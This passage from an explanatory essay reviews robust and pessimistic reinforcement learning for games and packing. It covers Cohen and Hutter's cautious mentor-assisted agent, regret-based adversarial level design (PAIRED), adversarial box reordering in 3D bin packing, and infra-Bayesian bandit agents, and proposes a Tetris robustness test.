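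Cohen and Hutter object that the method needs roughly correct probabilities everywhere, including in the disastrous positions it is supposed to avoid. This is a serious problem for a robot but a minor one in Tetris, where the probabilities are known from the rules. The larger obstacle in Tetris is the size of the game, because no computer can apply the equation exactly to 2²⁰⁰ possible boards, and the guarantee does not hold for a learned approximation.

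### When pessimism stops being useful

In 1994 Heger had already studied the most extreme version. His learning method, as Cohen and Hutter describe it, maximises the worst-case return. The equation no longer contains any probabilities, only the set of events that can happen at all:

$$V(s') = \min_{e\,:\,P(e \mid s') > 0} \ \max_a \,[\, r(s'+e,a) + \gamma V(f(s'+e,a)) \,]$$

Gaskett tested this kind of pessimism in 2003 and found that it did more harm than good, Cohen and Hutter report.

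A worst-case learner can choose poorly when every move could lead to disaster. In Guei's small Threes! game, one afterstate is worth 310 points on average but guarantees none, so the learner would rate it no higher than an afterstate where the game is certain to end immediately. If no available move guarantees any points, all the moves tie and the learner chooses arbitrarily. Breaking ties by average score would fix this, but the learner would still accept an average score 300 points lower to raise its guaranteed score from zero to one.

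Cohen and Hutter propose a milder agent. It ranks its models of the world by the probability it assigns them, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%, and maximises its worst-case value over those. It asks a mentor to choose the move if that value is zero, or if the mentor's way of playing looks sufficiently better than its own. They prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the agent gradually stops asking for help. Its caution might still leave it far below the best possible player. The agent is an idealisation that nobody could run on a real game without heavy approximation.

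### Training on regret

Pessimism also undermines training when an adversary designs the levels. An adversary rewarded whenever the agent scores badly can build levels that nobody can win, and the agent learns nothing from them. Rewarding the adversary for the agent's regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score, removes that incentive.

The two invented agents A and B from the start show the difference, with an impossible event added.

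| | Easy event | Hard event | Impossible event | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 100 | 60 | 0 | | |
| A | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The two agents tie on lowest score because both score zero on the impossible event. B is clearly better on largest regret, at 20 points to A's 50. An adversary that minimizes scores would always choose the impossible event. One that maximizes regret would choose the hard event for A and the easy event for B, because those are where each agent has the most room to improve.

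In most games the best possible score is unknown. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) estimates it with a second agent, in a method called PAIRED. An adversary sets the parameters θ of a level, such as where the walls go. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each play the level several times, and the estimated regret is

$$\text{regret}(\theta) \approx U(\text{antagonist}, \theta) - U(\text{protagonist}, \theta)$$

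where U is the score. The adversary and the antagonist learn to widen the gap, and the protagonist learns to close it. If neither agent can win a level, the gap is zero and the adversary earns nothing, so it has a reason to build levels that are difficult but solvable. The antagonist does the same job as the retrained agent in the frozen comparison, except that it keeps learning alongside the agent under test.

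The estimate depends on how well the antagonist plays. If neither agent has worked out how to solve a solvable level, that level earns the adversary as little reward as an impossible one, and the protagonist may never practise on it. In Tetris, the estimate could instead be too high if the adversary specified whole piece sequences. An antagonist that met the same sequence often enough could memorise it and become an offline player. Gehnen and Venier proved that such a player can outperform an ordinary one by any margin, so the adversary would be rewarded for forks that no ordinary player could foresee.

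Training on regret can also lower the average score. When hard events occur one time in ten, choosing B over A lowers the average by 13 points and worst-case regret by 30 points. If training finds the right policy, the agent won't fall far below what was possible, but its worst-case score may still be low.

### An adversary that reorders boxes

The closest experiment on adversarial ordering is in warehouse packing, which is not a game. In online 3D bin packing, boxes arrive on a conveyor belt and the packer must place each one before the next, much like Tetris without row clearing. Pan and colleagues used a cubic bin with sides of length 10 and boxes with sides of 1 to 5, chosen at random. The score is the share of the bin's volume filled when the packer can't place another box.

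Pan and colleagues' attacker is a neural network that takes the bin and the next N boxes as input and moves one of those boxes to the front of the queue. It is trained to make the packer's score as low as possible. The attacker can't create new boxes, so N limits its power much as the size of the bag limits bad luck in Tetris. They trained a separate attacker against each packing method. The table gives the percentage of the bin filled by two learned packers, PCT and CDRL, and two hand-written ones, HMM and DBL.

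| Method | No attack | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 15 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | 76.6 | 63.6 | 58.7 | 50.9 | 40.5 |
| CDRL | 74.1 | 61.5 | 56.1 | 54.6 | 51.0 |
| HMM | 56.1 | 49.1 | 46.5 | 43.4 | 40.4 |
| DBL | 63.6 | 40.4 | 28.5 | 26.0 | 21.3 |

PCT has the best average, but choosing a packer by its average would mean choosing one of the more fragile methods. PCT falls behind CDRL once the attacker can see 15 boxes, and when it can see 20, PCT does no better than HMM, which started 20 points lower.

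Some of the fall may come from a strong attacker changing the mix of boxes the packer has to place, as well as their order. Attackers with a longer view tend to bring small boxes forward, and Pan and colleagues say that small boxes make packing harder.

Pan and colleagues then trained packers to resist. An earlier method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), trains the packer only on sequences that an attacker has reordered. Their own method, AR2L, aims for a weighted sum,

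$$\text{ordinary score} + \alpha \times \text{score under attack}$$

with α between 0 and 1. In the exact version, a third network also reorders the boxes. It earns the same reward as the packer but pays a penalty for straying from the ordinary order and another for straying from the attacker's choices. The packer then practises on sequences that lie between the two.

In a second test, the packer could see the same ten boxes as the attacker. Under attack, PCT without robust training filled 55.7% of the bin, compared with 63.3% for RARL and 63.8% for AR2L with α = 1. On ordinary sequences, with no attacker, nearly all of the twelve policies filled between 73% and 78%. AR2L with α = 1 filled slightly less than PCT on these sequences, and RARL filled less than AR2L. Robust training therefore gained about eight points under attack and lost at most a few points on ordinary sequences.

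The stronger the attackers in training, the worse the agents scored on ordinary sequences. Training against the weakest attackers raised the ordinary score, which Pan and colleagues attributed to better generalisation. When trained against attackers that saw 20 boxes, no version of AR2L matched PCT on ordinary sequences.

Some of PCT's loss may have been avoidable. Each policy faced its own attacker, so the scores don't come from the same sequences. But if AR2L's attacker was close to the strongest possible, AR2L would fill roughly 63.8% or more against any attacker of that kind, including the one that held PCT to 55.7%. At least eight points of PCT's loss would then be due to PCT. A stronger attacker might lower AR2L's score and shrink that figure.

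Pan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on their weighted sum, but it isn't useful for the packing experiments. The bound subtracts a term with (1 − γ)² in the denominator, and the experiments set γ to 1, which makes the term infinite, so the support for AR2L comes from the experimental results.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every possible world a probability and maximises its average score. A robust agent assigns no probabilities within its allowed set of worlds and plans for the worst one. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory in which the agent averages over the uncertainty it can put numbers on and assumes the worst about the rest. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working agent of this type.

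The agent keeps a set Ψ of evaluators. Each has a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and an offset b, and rates a plan with score f by its lowest value over the set:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}[f] = \min_{(\lambda,\mu,b) \in \Psi} \big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b\big)$$

The offset holds the value of outcomes that the agent's observations have ruled out. This keeps later decisions consistent with the plan the agent would have chosen at the start. If Ψ contains only one evaluator, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian agent, and in four simple tests its results matched the Bayesian agent's exactly.

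All the environments are tiny. Most are two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers and each pays out with some probability. In one, the first lever's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process may change both probabilities before every pull. The agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payout. At worst, that chance is 0.3 lower than the other lever's, while an agent that always pulled the first lever could be 0.5 lower. The advantage is modest because, as Aryal and colleagues point out, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull the second lever.

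The most informative test has two levers and a possible hidden risk. One lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the better lever also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which lever gives rewards more often, but none to whether the world is risky.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
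|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. With those numbers, the trapped lever is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 points per pull on average and the other lever 0.3, so each pull of the trapped lever loses 9.6 points relative to the other. The cautious agent typically pulls it once and then avoids it. In a safe world, avoiding that lever loses 0.4 points per pull, on about 99 of the 100 pulls.

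The infra-Bayesian agent outperforms a Bayesian agent only when the Bayesian agent's prior is badly wrong. In every safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowers its reward. If q is the prior probability of a risky world, avoiding the better lever gives a higher expected reward when 9.6q is more than 0.4(1 − q), which means q above 4%. A Bayesian agent that initially gave a risky world a 10% probability would therefore avoid that lever too.

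Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which the rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's policy. The agent chose correctly at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the rewards and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

No position in any of these tests leads to another, so the agent never has to plan. Playing Tetris or 2048 consists almost entirely of planning. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step decisions, large sets of hypotheses and neural networks as future work.

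### Adversaries the agent has never met

If a program solves a robust Markov decision process exactly, its policy is guaranteed to score at least the robust value against every adversary whose probabilities stay inside the uncertainty set, including adversaries that didn't exist during training. The guarantee doesn't cover adversaries outside the set. Nobody has an exact solution for a full-sized game, so tests are needed to determine whether trained robustness carries over to new adversaries.

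The evidence so far is limited. In the packing study, training and testing used the same kind of attacker, which could reorder boxes but not change their sizes. The agents that learned SZ-Tetris trained and played under one randomiser, and knewjade's HATETRIS network trained against one rule. In the trap bandit, the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses already included the risky world, so the trap was not a new kind of event for it.

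A direct test in Tetris would need little compute. Buffer PPO takes under three minutes per run, so training five agents under each of four piece rules would take about an hour. The rules could be independent draws, the seven-bag, random S and Z pieces, and strict alternation. Playing all twenty agents under all four rules would fill in the missing values of F. The scores with independent draws would show how much robust training lowers performance in ordinary play, which the SZ-Tetris studies leave out. If the agents trained on random S and Z pieces also beat the ordinary agents when pieces came in long runs, which none of the twenty had trained on, that would be evidence that robustness carries over.
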